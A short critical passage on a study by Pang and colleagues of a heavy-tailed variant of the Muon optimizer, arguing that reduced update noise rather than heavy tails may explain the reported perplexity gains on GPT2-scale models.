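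To test whether the heavier tail itself helps, Pang and colleagues used a variant that replaces the singular values of the averaged gradients with a fixed heavy-tailed sequence, whose k-th value is k^(−0.25). It beat Muon by 0.28 and 0.58 on the two smallest models, and they conclude that the heavy tail helps in itself. But the variant keeps the directions in their original order, from strongest to weakest, so it also gives smaller updates to the noisy ones. Less noise in the updates could improve the model and produce heavier tails in the weights without either effect causing the other.

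Making the updates heavier-tailed also helps only up to a small value of p. For GPT2-small, perplexity fell from 22.46 at p = 0 (Muon) to 22.20 at p = 0.125, then rose to 22.49 at p = 0.2 and 22.83 at p = 0.25. Pang and colleagues chose p by comparing perplexities, since they could not have found the best value from the exponents alone.
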